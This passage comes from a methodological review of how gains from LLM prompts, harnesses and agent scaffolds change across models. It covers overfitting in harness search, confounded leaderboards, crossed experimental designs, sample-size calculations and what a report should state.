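Khan's classification of the errors suggests a count less favourable to Sculpting. Two of GPT-4o's three errors with Sculpting were of kinds it never made with chain-of-thought. If chain-of-thought answered both of those questions correctly, Sculpting's rules corrected six answers and made two correct answers wrong, and p rises to 0.29. One of the corrections Khan describes is also doubtful. The question lists the terms 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 and states a rule that makes the sixth term 18. But the listed terms rise by 1, 2, 3 and 4, which makes the next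 one 17, the answer Khan marked wrong.

The loss on GPT-5 is better supported. On the full benchmark, the model made 79 errors with Sculpting and 48 with chain-of-thought. Khan doesn't report how many questions GPT-5 got wrong with both prompts, but p is at most about 0.008 whatever the overlap. The parser can't explain the loss either, since it favours the prompt that asks for "Final Answer:". However, Sculpting matched the bare question, so the rules hurt GPT-5 only in comparison with chain-of-thought. There is also some doubt about which model was tested, because the paper lists a GPT-5 version dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

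Khan wrote the rules after studying the errors of less capable models. The experiment therefore measures a frozen gain and does not test whether rules based on GPT-5's own errors would have helped GPT-5.

### A strong model writes the harness for a weaker one

In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a strong language model, the *builder*, writes a harness for a weaker *target* model, whose weights stay fixed. The tasks come from four benchmarks about what characters believe or want. The builder could test its harness on 195 questions, and the researchers then ran the finished version on 3,900.

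With GPT-5.4-mini as the target and Claude Opus 4.7 as the builder, accuracy rose with the builder's reasoning effort:

| Builder's reasoning effort | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No harness | 48.8% |
| Low | 71.1% |
| Medium | 79.3% |
| High | 80.7% |
| Extra-high | 85.6% |

Each figure with a harness is an average over six builds. The 3,900 questions seem to include the 195 that the builder saw. Accuracy on those 195 was about 2 points higher on average, so including them would raise the overall score by only about a tenth of a point.

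These results make equal tuning effort harder to define. Across all builders, how many times a builder tested its harness barely correlated with final accuracy (r = 0.17), so two developers who try the same number of versions may have put in very different amounts of useful effort.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the target model. Many of the harnesses answer questions with ordinary code, and those that answered more questions this way tended to score higher (r = 0.72). One harness, built by Opus 4.7 at extra-high effort, answered every question with code or fixed rules and scored 87.9%. It would score the same with any model, so it would add 39 points to GPT-5.4-mini and 12 to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 76.1% alone. The gain would be smaller for more capable models even though the scaffold never used them.

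Five builders also wrote separate harnesses for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the gains can be compared with each model using harnesses tuned to it. On average, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 48.8% to 75.0% and Gemini from 76.1% to 87.1%. Gemini gained less in percentage points (11.0 vs. 26.2), share of errors removed (46% vs. 51%) and log-odds (0.75 vs. 1.15). But on BigToM, the easiest benchmark to solve with code, both models started near 50% and gained about the same, 39 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 42 for Gemini. On the other benchmarks, Gemini often had little room to improve. It started at 98% on MuMA-ToM and lost 2 points, and it fell from 82% to 77% on Hi-ToM.

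Retuning for a strong model doesn't guarantee a gain. Gemini did worse with the harness than without it in 9 of 20 pairings of a builder and a benchmark, while GPT-5.4-mini never did worse with it. In those 9 cases, a developer could have kept the baseline if the drop had shown up on the validation questions.

### A frozen harness and a full context window

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, developed a set of rules for a coding harness with one model, Qwen3.6, and then moved them unchanged to three others. The baseline harness kept the whole history in the model's context and ended the run when the context window was full. The new rules shortened old tool results once the window was half full, and stepped in when the model kept repeating a failed command. All four models worked on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with a window of 20,480 tokens:

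| Model | Solved, baseline | Solved, new rules | Gain (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 16 | 25 | 9 |
| Devstral | 22 | 53 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8 | 32 | 54 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6 | 43 | 72 | 29 |

The rules transferred well, although Nemotron's gain could be due to chance (p = 0.064). The size of the gain has no clear relation to the baseline score.

With Qwen3.6, the gain shrank as the window grew, from 29 tasks at 20,480 tokens to 11 at 43,008. At 262,144 tokens, the model solved 102 tasks with the baseline and 101 with the new rules. The gains would probably also disappear for the other three models, but Lewis tested the wider windows only with Qwen3.6. If newer models usually run with longer windows, the gain from these rules will shrink over time, even for models that are no better at programming.

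The experiment didn't match compute. At the smallest window, runs with the new rules used 80.7 million prompt tokens in total, compared with 37.8 million for the baseline, because baseline runs often ended early. Lewis also chose the settings partly from earlier runs on the same benchmark families, so the Qwen3.6 result isn't a test on entirely new tasks.

### Separate tasks for tuning and testing

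A scaffold can be tuned to the tasks as well as to the model, especially when a program tries many versions. Suppose 60 scaffolds are equally good, and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of about 2 points. The highest-scoring one will, on average, score about 4.6 points above its true level, and a developer who reports that score will report a gain that doesn't exist.

The remedy is to divide the tasks into three sets. The developer or optimiser reads failures on the *training* tasks, uses the *validation* tasks to choose which version to keep, and runs the *test* tasks only at the end. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used 110 training, 50 validation and 108 test tasks, all software repairs, and noted that many harness optimisers are evaluated on the same benchmark they search on. In its experiments, an existing optimiser, Meta-Harness, raised test accuracy from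 34.0% to 39.2% when the researchers used the validation tasks to choose the version, but only to 35.8% when they took the last one.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) optimises harnesses with a coding agent that reads the code, scores and logs of every earlier harness, then proposes and runs new ones. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses. In one experiment, the agent designed a harness that finds solved problems similar to the one at hand and shows them to the model. The search used GPT-OSS-20B and 250 olympiad-level math problems, and the test used 200 new problems.

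Lee and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7 points on "five held-out models", but one of the five is GPT-OSS-20B, the model used in the search. It gained 3.0 points, while the other four gained about 5.1 on average, so there is no sign that the harness is specially fitted to the search model. Plain keyword search for similar problems gained 3.4 points on average, so the automatic search for a harness added only 1.3.

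For coding, Lee and colleagues searched for a harness and tested it on the same 89 tasks from TerminalBench-2. They argue that the benchmark is too small to split. They checked the harness for text copied from particular tasks, but that check can't rule out that the search picked a harness that scored well by luck. The new harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for the hand-built harness the search started from, a difference of one or two tasks.

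Other researchers found that harnesses from Meta-Harness do poorly on new benchmarks. In *TransHarness* (2026), one scored 69.0% on an unseen set of programming tasks, below the 73.2% of the harness the search started from. *Harmony Harness* (2026) moved harnesses between two security benchmarks, and they fell below the baseline in both directions, by 3.6 and 10.0 points. Its own method separates general improvements from benchmark-specific ones and transfers only the general ones, which gained 14.2 and 23.3 points.

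*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) gives an example of this kind of overfitting in code. A text-classification harness found by search chooses its prompt by checking whether there are at least 30 possible labels and whether their average length is over 40. Those thresholds suited the datasets used in the search. On three new datasets, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right fell by 6 to 11 points.

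New tasks from the same benchmark don't always expose the problem. According to *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), the strong model that writes a harness may build prior knowledge of the benchmark into the code. The harness then does well on the new tasks too, for reasons that won't carry over to other work.

### Searched harnesses on other models

Results for harnesses moved to a new model are mixed. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tested the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 with harnesses that several optimisers had produced using Claude Opus 4.6. The harness from Meta-Harness scored 30.2%, about the same as the default agent's 30.0%, while AutoSaddler's own scored 35.6%. Wang, Ge and colleagues moved ten frozen harnesses to new models and found an average gain close to zero. Fixes for common tool errors transferred, but fixes for one model's quirks did not.

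Other studies found gains on every model they tried. *Harness^2* (2026) refined a harness for Gemini 3.5 Flash and moved it to three other models. On coding tasks, GLM-5 gained 17.3 points, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 2.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 0.3. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness found by a search with GPT-5.3-Codex added 8.4 points for that model and between 3.8 and 23.3 for six others. The benchmark's held-out split has only 18 tasks.

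*StarHarness* (2026) gives the clearest picture of a frozen gain across capability, because it moves a harness tuned on GPT-5.4 to both a weaker and a stronger model from the same developer. These are the scores without and with the harness, and the gains in points:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 (tuned on) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | 33.1 to 79.4 (+46.3) | 40.0 to 75.0 (+35.0) | 50.8 to 78.7 (+27.9) |
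| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 13.6 to 31.1 (+17.5) | 23.3 to 43.7 (+20.4) | 37.8 to 48.5 (+10.7) |
| AutomationBench | 29.6 to 70.0 (+40.4) | 57.1 to 83.2 (+26.1) | 59.6 to 84.9 (+25.3) |

GPT-5.5 gained the fewest points on all three benchmarks. But the share of its errors that were removed was the smallest of the three models on EnterpriseOps-Gym, about the same as GPT-5.4's on ITBench, and the largest on AutomationBench. GPT-5.5 also ran at a higher reasoning setting than the other two models on EnterpriseOps-Gym.

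GPT-5.4-mini gained more than GPT-5.4 on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that the harness was not closely fitted to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 may have gained less because its baseline was higher or because the harness addresses mistakes that model no longer makes. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to repeat the search with GPT-5.5 and test the resulting harness on all three models. Estimating the model–scaffold interaction also requires testing harnesses on models they were not tuned for.

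## A crossed experiment, step by step

To find out how a scaffold's gain changes from model to model, researchers need a *crossed design*, in which every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks. Leaderboards hold results for hundreds of model-scaffold pairings, but almost none of those results are crossed, so they can rarely substitute for this experiment.

### Why leaderboards can't answer the question

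Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, each covering all 500 tasks. The runs involve 111 models and 65 scaffolds, but 93 of the models appear in a single scaffold, and 39 of the scaffolds appear with a single model. If a team runs a new model in its own new scaffold and solves 70% of the tasks, nobody can tell how much of that score to credit to each. (The 93 is a little inflated. Teams did not name the model in 34 runs, and Bulut had to count each of those as a separate model.)

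Other benchmarks are no better. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) searched for earlier results from 12 current models and settings on nine agent benchmarks. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of those models in the same scaffold. Records are also poor. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that only 61 of 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified had a single usable model label.

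### Splitting a score into model, scaffold and pair

Bulut uses an *item response model*, the kind of formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but splits the ability of each run into parts. If P is the chance that a run solves a task, then

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + μ + γ + δ − xβ − ε.

- **β₀** is the overall level, which all runs share.
- **μ** is the contribution of the model, the same in every scaffold.
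- **γ** is the contribution of the scaffold, the same for every model.
- **δ** is the pair term, or whatever remains of the run's ability after adding μ and γ.
- **xβ** is the part of the task's difficulty that known features predict, such as which code repository it comes from.
- **ε** is the rest of the task's difficulty.

The equation is a *mixed-effects* model because β₀ and β are fixed numbers, while μ, γ, δ and ε are random effects. Bulut assumes that the μ values of all models come from a bell curve centred on zero, estimates its variance, and does the same for the other random effects. Each component's share of ability is its variance divided by the total. In the crossed part of the SWE-bench data, the variances are 5.11 for models, 0.85 for scaffolds and 0.31 for pairs, so the model's share is 5.11/6.27, or 81%.

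| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed part (35 runs) | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed part (98 runs) | 91% | 5% | 4% |

To get the crossed part, Bulut repeatedly removed any run whose model appeared with only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one model. Most runs in the top row are the only run with their model and the only run with their scaffold, so the split of credit between the two depends largely on the bell-curve assumption. That makes the 38% for scaffolds hard to trust. The second row has better support, but it is imprecise because it covers only 10 models and 10 scaffolds. Its 95% intervals are 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the scaffold.

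*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a fully crossed test, ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 shared tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run solved a task, and the scaffold explained 0.3%, a ratio similar to Bulut's. Only the ratio is comparable, because the outcome of a single run depends mostly on the task and on luck, which makes both shares small.

#### Where a trend would show up

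In this equation, a scaffold with γ = 0.5 adds 0.5 to the log-odds of every model. Only δ, the smallest of the three shares, can represent a log-odds gain that shrinks or grows with capability.

A small share can still matter. The standard deviation of δ on SWE-bench Verified is 0.54. If a run has a 62% chance of solving a task when its model and scaffold contribute as usual, a pairing that does one standard deviation better than expected has a 74% chance. This 12-point difference is as large as many of the gains in earlier sections. The shares also depend on which models are in the data. A leaderboard that mixes models from several years has a large spread in μ, which makes the other two shares look small.

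The variance of δ also can't show whether gains fall steadily as models become more capable or each scaffold happens to suit a few models at random, because both patterns can produce the same variance.

### Do model and scaffold simply add up?

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, had used much the same equation without δ, and concluded that ability splits into model and scaffold parts "without pairwise interaction terms". But Liu and colleagues compared pairs of models that had both run in the same two scaffolds, and in six of nine comparisons the gap between the scaffolds differed significantly between the models.

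Ge and colleagues' evidence is weak on this point. They predicted held-out results and scored the predictions by how often a success received a higher predicted chance than a failure. Adding the two abilities scored 0.939, while using only the larger scored 0.937, as did using only the smaller. A measure that hardly changes when the formula drops one of the abilities won't detect a modest interaction. Bulut's results suggest why, since within a run the predictions did no better than ranking tasks by how many other runs had solved them. Ge and colleagues also warn that their result may stop holding as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

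Liu and colleagues' evidence has a different problem. Their most striking case compares Agentless, a simple scaffold, with an agent from the company EPAM. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved about 12 percentage points more of the tasks, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the EPAM agent was slightly ahead. The EPAM figure for Claude is an average of three submissions from different dates, which solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Agentless solved about 250 with the same model. Against the lowest EPAM submission, it would have led by around 10 points, almost as much as with GPT-4o, and the interaction would have nearly vanished. The significance tests account for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes, but not for differences between submissions with the same label.

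In Bulut's analysis, dropping δ makes the equation fit much worse on both benchmarks, so abilities don't strictly add up. But the additive part predicted unseen pairings fairly well, missing the score by an average of 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Bulut points out that δ also absorbs run-to-run luck and unrecorded differences, such as a newer version of the scaffold. When Bulut predicted a second submission from an earlier one with the same model and scaffold, the 95% interval contained the result only 58% of the time. We can't tell from these data how much of δ is a real interaction, because the teams chose their own pairings and mostly ran them once.

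### Do rankings survive a change of scaffold?

Kapoor and colleagues ran their own tests, 21,730 runs in all, at a total price of about $40,000. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, they tried most models in two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser-Use:

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| o3 (medium effort) | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
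| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% |

GPT-5 comes first in one scaffold and fourth in the other. Kapoor and colleagues summarise the pattern by saying that Claude models do better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models do better in SeeAct, though GPT-4.1 is an exception. Capability doesn't explain this pattern, since each company's strongest model is near the top in at least one column.

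Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, turned this kind of comparison into a number, using an enlarged version of the same data. Their *inter-scaffold reliability* measures how far two scaffolds, chosen at random, would rank the same models alike on the same tasks. With many tasks it is approximately

M / (M + I),

where M is the variance of the differences between models that persist across scaffolds, and I is the variance of the model–scaffold interaction. A value of 1 means that changing the scaffold never changes the ranking. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of research papers. By the formula, the interaction on Online Mind2Web varies over five times as much as the models do, while on CORE-Bench Hard it varies about a sixth as much.

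The lower estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the data are far from crossed. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, the 14 model-scaffold pairings covered 13 models, so only one model ran in both scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues also show that adding tasks doesn't solve this problem. Averaging over k scaffolds turns the formula into M / (M + I/k), which doesn't depend on the number of tasks. On Online Mind2Web, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, whereas about 17 scaffolds would raise it to 0.75. The same leaderboards rank fixed pairings of model and scaffold very reliably (0.94 to 0.99), so a buyer who will use one of the listed pairings can trust the order, but a reader can't rely on it to tell which model is better.

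Bulut's variances imply a reliability of about 0.95 on both coding benchmarks, well above this range. This is probably because the models on those leaderboards span a much wider range of ability and the scaffolds are all command-line coding agents.

### State the question and choose the models

The experiment starts with a question whose answer could be yes or no, such as whether a planner's gain over a baseline with the same tools and tokens shrinks as models become more capable. The researchers must then choose the unit of gain, the measure of capability and the size of change that would matter. They must also decide whether to use one frozen scaffold for every model or retune it for each.

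Models should cover a wide range of capability, because a trend is invisible among near-equals. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports a rare controlled crossing, with three harnesses of increasing complexity, 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two runs of each pairing. These are the shares of tasks solved, in percent:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved | Full | Gain, minimal to full |
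|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |

On average, scores varied 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models. But the researchers picked these models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, and built the harnesses to differ, so those two choices largely explain the ratio. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* restricts its thesis to models of comparable strength, and the experiment provides no evidence about weaker or stronger ones.

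Each model family should also cover a range of capability. Models from one developer share much of their training, so comparing three sizes from the same release isolates capability better than comparing three companies' products. The experiment needs several families because one developer's models may all suit a scaffold for reasons unrelated to capability, as the Mind2Web results suggest. Including two versions of the same tier would also help separate the effect of tier from that of release date, which Starace's choice of Claude models could not do.

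### Choose the scaffolds and the baselines

The baseline should be the strongest simple alternative to the scaffold. A question-answering scaffold should be compared with direct answers, obtained by asking the model to answer immediately and, where the interface allows it, by forcing it to. It should also be compared with either a vote over several sampled answers or a longer chain of thought, using the same compute as the scaffold. An agent scaffold should be compared with a minimal harness that has the same tools.

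When a scaffold has several parts, the experiment should also cross those parts with each other. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested office agents with two additions, called skills and meta, separately and together. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in one harness, skills raised task success by 22 points and meta by 26, and the two effects roughly added up. With stronger models, either addition alone raised success from near zero to between 55% and 60%, and adding the other then helped little. A researcher who tested meta only on agents that already had skills would have concluded that it helped the weak model but not the strong ones, even though a strong model without skills gained over 50 points from it. *ClawsBench* attributes the pattern to a ceiling, meaning that the remaining tasks were too hard for either addition to help.

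Specialised and general scaffolds also need separate columns, because averaging them would hide a trend that held for only one kind. Kapoor and colleagues found that an agent built for CORE-Bench Hard beat their general-purpose agent in 9 of 12 comparisons, and one built for software repairs did so in 11 of 12.

### Run every pair, several times

Repeats matter because agents often fail a task they solved the last time. *MultiVerse* (2026) ran 12 models in five harnesses on 396 tasks, three times each, for 71,280 attempts. Rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome on about 21.6% of tasks, and switching from the bare harness to a fuller one changed it on 24.7%. Only about 3 of those 24.7 points come from the harness, and the rest is chance variation between runs. A researcher who ran each condition once and counted the changed outcomes would overestimate the harness's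 influence about eightfold.

The order of the runs matters too. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice and that resellers may serve more heavily compressed versions under the same name. If all the baseline runs came first, such a change would look like an effect of the scaffold. *SpecPath* (2026), which tested coding agents on changing specifications, offers a good protocol. It planned 1,470 runs with seven models, two scaffolds and three repeats, shuffled the runs within each repeat, and finished one repeat before starting the next. It also checked all 14 model-scaffold pairings before the main experiment and did not quietly replace any model service that failed.

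### Log failures apart from wrong answers

Agents can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning. Kapoor and colleagues had a language model read 1,634 logs from three benchmarks. In roughly 40% or more of failed tasks, the agent had hit an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing software package. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, this happened in 56% of failures and 2% of successes. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two of the scaffolds used a different copy of a programming tool than the grader did, and 13 attempts failed because the grader crashed.

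Such faults look exactly like an interaction if they affect some pairings more than others. Bulut found two SWE-bench files that marked most or all tasks as unsolved, although the reported scores were 69.6% and 52.8%. Including those two runs among 168 would have raised the variance of the pair term from 0.29 to 1.67.

Researchers therefore need to classify how each run ends. A wrong answer, an exhausted budget and a crash inside the scaffold all count as failures, because a user would experience them too. If the model's provider has an outage or the grader malfunctions, researchers should repeat the run under the same settings. Liu and colleagues recommend setting the rule for missing results in advance, and reporting the score both ways along with the number of missing runs. Starace's interrupted Claude runs show how much the choice of rule can matter.

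Checking the logs can also reveal scores that are too high. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for the runs when they discovered that the worked examples in one customer-service scaffold came from the benchmark's own tasks. They excluded the scaffold from their analysis.

### How many tasks

For each task, let the change be +1 if the scaffold turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The average change is the gain. If the scaffold changes whether the answer is correct on 20% of tasks and the gain is modest, the variance of the change is about 0.20. Comparing two models means subtracting one gain from the other, so if each model's change has a variance of 0.20 and the changes are independent, the variances add up to 0.40.

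To detect a true difference d in gains, the number of tasks has to be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.40 / d².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting a difference of d = 5 points takes 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 tasks, and d = 10 points takes about 310. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 8 points, while the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 are enough only if the difference is about 19 points.

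If both models gain on the same tasks, the changes are correlated and fewer tasks will do. Repeats also help. *MultiVerse*'s figures allow a rough estimate of how much, because they separate luck (21.6% of tasks) from real differences between harnesses (3.1%). With R runs of each condition, the variance of the average change on a task is about 0.031 + 0.216/R. For a 5-point difference between two models:

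| Runs per condition | Tasks needed | Runs per model and condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,550 | 1,550 |
| 3 | 650 | 1,950 |
| 5 | 470 | 2,350 |

New tasks are a better use of money than repeats, but few agent benchmarks have 1,550 tasks, and repeats are often the only option.

In the earlier three-by-three experiment, GLM-5.1 gained 4.5 points more from the full harness than the other two models did. With 100 tasks and two runs, the standard error of such a difference is about 5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. So could the six reversals in the ranking of the models, most of which depend on differences of 3 points or less.

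#### How many models

Comparing two models can't establish a trend. The number of models matters as much as the number of tasks, because each scaffold suits some models better than others for reasons unrelated to capability. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Bulut's term for each model-scaffold pair has a standard deviation of 0.31 in log-odds. A gain involves two of these terms, one for the scaffold and one for the baseline, so gains would scatter around any trend with a standard deviation of about 0.44, or 11 percentage points for a model near 50%.

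Suppose the models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 14 points and the gain falls by 4 points for every 10 points of capability, the slope Yang and Shi estimated. Detecting that slope with 80% power would take about (2.8 × 11 / (14 × 0.4))², or 30 models, however many tasks each one attempts. A slope half as steep would take about 120. Some of Bulut's 11-point scatter is run-to-run luck, so fewer models may be enough. Running the same models on three benchmarks would cut 30 to about 10, but only if a scaffold that suits a model on one benchmark is no more likely to suit it on the others. Yang and Shi had six models, which helps explain why their interval included both positive and negative slopes.

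### Test the interaction and publish the results

With a crossed set of results, the researchers can add the trend to Bulut's equation directly:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + μ + γ + κC + δ − (difficulty of the task).

C is the model's capability, measured on other tasks, and κ is a separate slope for each scaffold, set to zero for the baseline. As models improve, a scaffold's gain in log-odds shrinks if κ is negative and stays constant if κ is zero. We keep the pair term in the equation so that the test compares the trend with the scatter between pairings. Without it, a few mismatched pairings could look like a highly significant trend, because thousands of task results would seem to support it.

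κ measures the trend in log-odds only. The researchers should also report the gain in points for each model, and say whether any results cross, since no change of unit can remove a crossing. If they test many pairs of models or scaffolds, they need a correction for multiple tests. Liu and colleagues and *ClawsBench* use Holm's method, which demands stronger evidence from each result as the number of tests grows.

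Finally, they should publish the outcome of every attempt at every task, so that later researchers can change the unit, drop faulty tasks or add a new model to the same grid. Both Bulut and Liu and colleagues could reanalyse SWE-bench without running any models only because its maintainers publish results task by task.

### One locked harness or a full crossing

At about $1.84 per run, the average price that Kapoor and colleagues paid, a full crossing the size of *MultiVerse* would cost around $130,000. A *locked-harness* protocol, which runs every model in one specified harness, would cut that to about $26,000.

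The locked design is enough for someone comparing models for use in that harness, but the ranking may not hold in others. Locking SeeAct would have put GPT-5 first on Online Mind2Web, and locking Browser-Use would have put Claude Sonnet 4 first. Locking would have done less harm on the coding tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, because two of the three models scored about the same in every scaffold. The third, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in a scaffold called Pi than in the other two, so a leaderboard locked to Pi would have underrated it. *Finding the Right Fit* notes that a leaderboard that fixes either the model or the scaffold can't measure the interaction between them.

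A locked harness also can't show whether the gain persists, because there is no second harness to compare it with. The smallest experiment that can is one that tests two models with each of two harnesses, which *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* treats as the minimum for separating their effects. This experiment can show that the gain differs between the models, but not why, because the models differ in much besides capability.

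As a compromise for leaderboards, Bulut suggests running every new model in one fixed reference scaffold and a few strong models in every new scaffold. To study persistence, the models run in every new scaffold should also include weak and middling ones, or the results will show only how much scaffolds help strong models. If the question is about one particular scaffold, a fixed budget is better spent on two conditions and many models than on many scaffolds and few models. A claim about scaffolds in general requires testing several of them, for the reason Hardy and colleagues give about rankings.

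### What a report must state

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a "Harness Card" with seven headings, from the tools and the context policy to retries, checks and permissions. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, adds the provider to the list, since two services may handle the same model differently. For a study of persistence, a shorter list covers the essentials:

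- The question, the unit of gain and the planned test, with the date on which the researchers fixed them.
- Each model's exact version, provider, reasoning setting and capability score, and the source of that score.
- Each scaffold's version, prompts, tools and limits, and the models and tasks on which its developers tuned it.
- How the baseline produced its answers, and how its tokens, price and tools compare with the scaffold's for each model.
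- The number of tasks and repeats, the order of the runs, and the smallest difference in gains that the design could detect.
- The number of runs that ended in each kind of failure, and the scores under both ways of counting missing runs.
- The gain for every pairing, with its interval, including pairings where the scaffold did harm.
- The result of every attempt at every task, with the logs.
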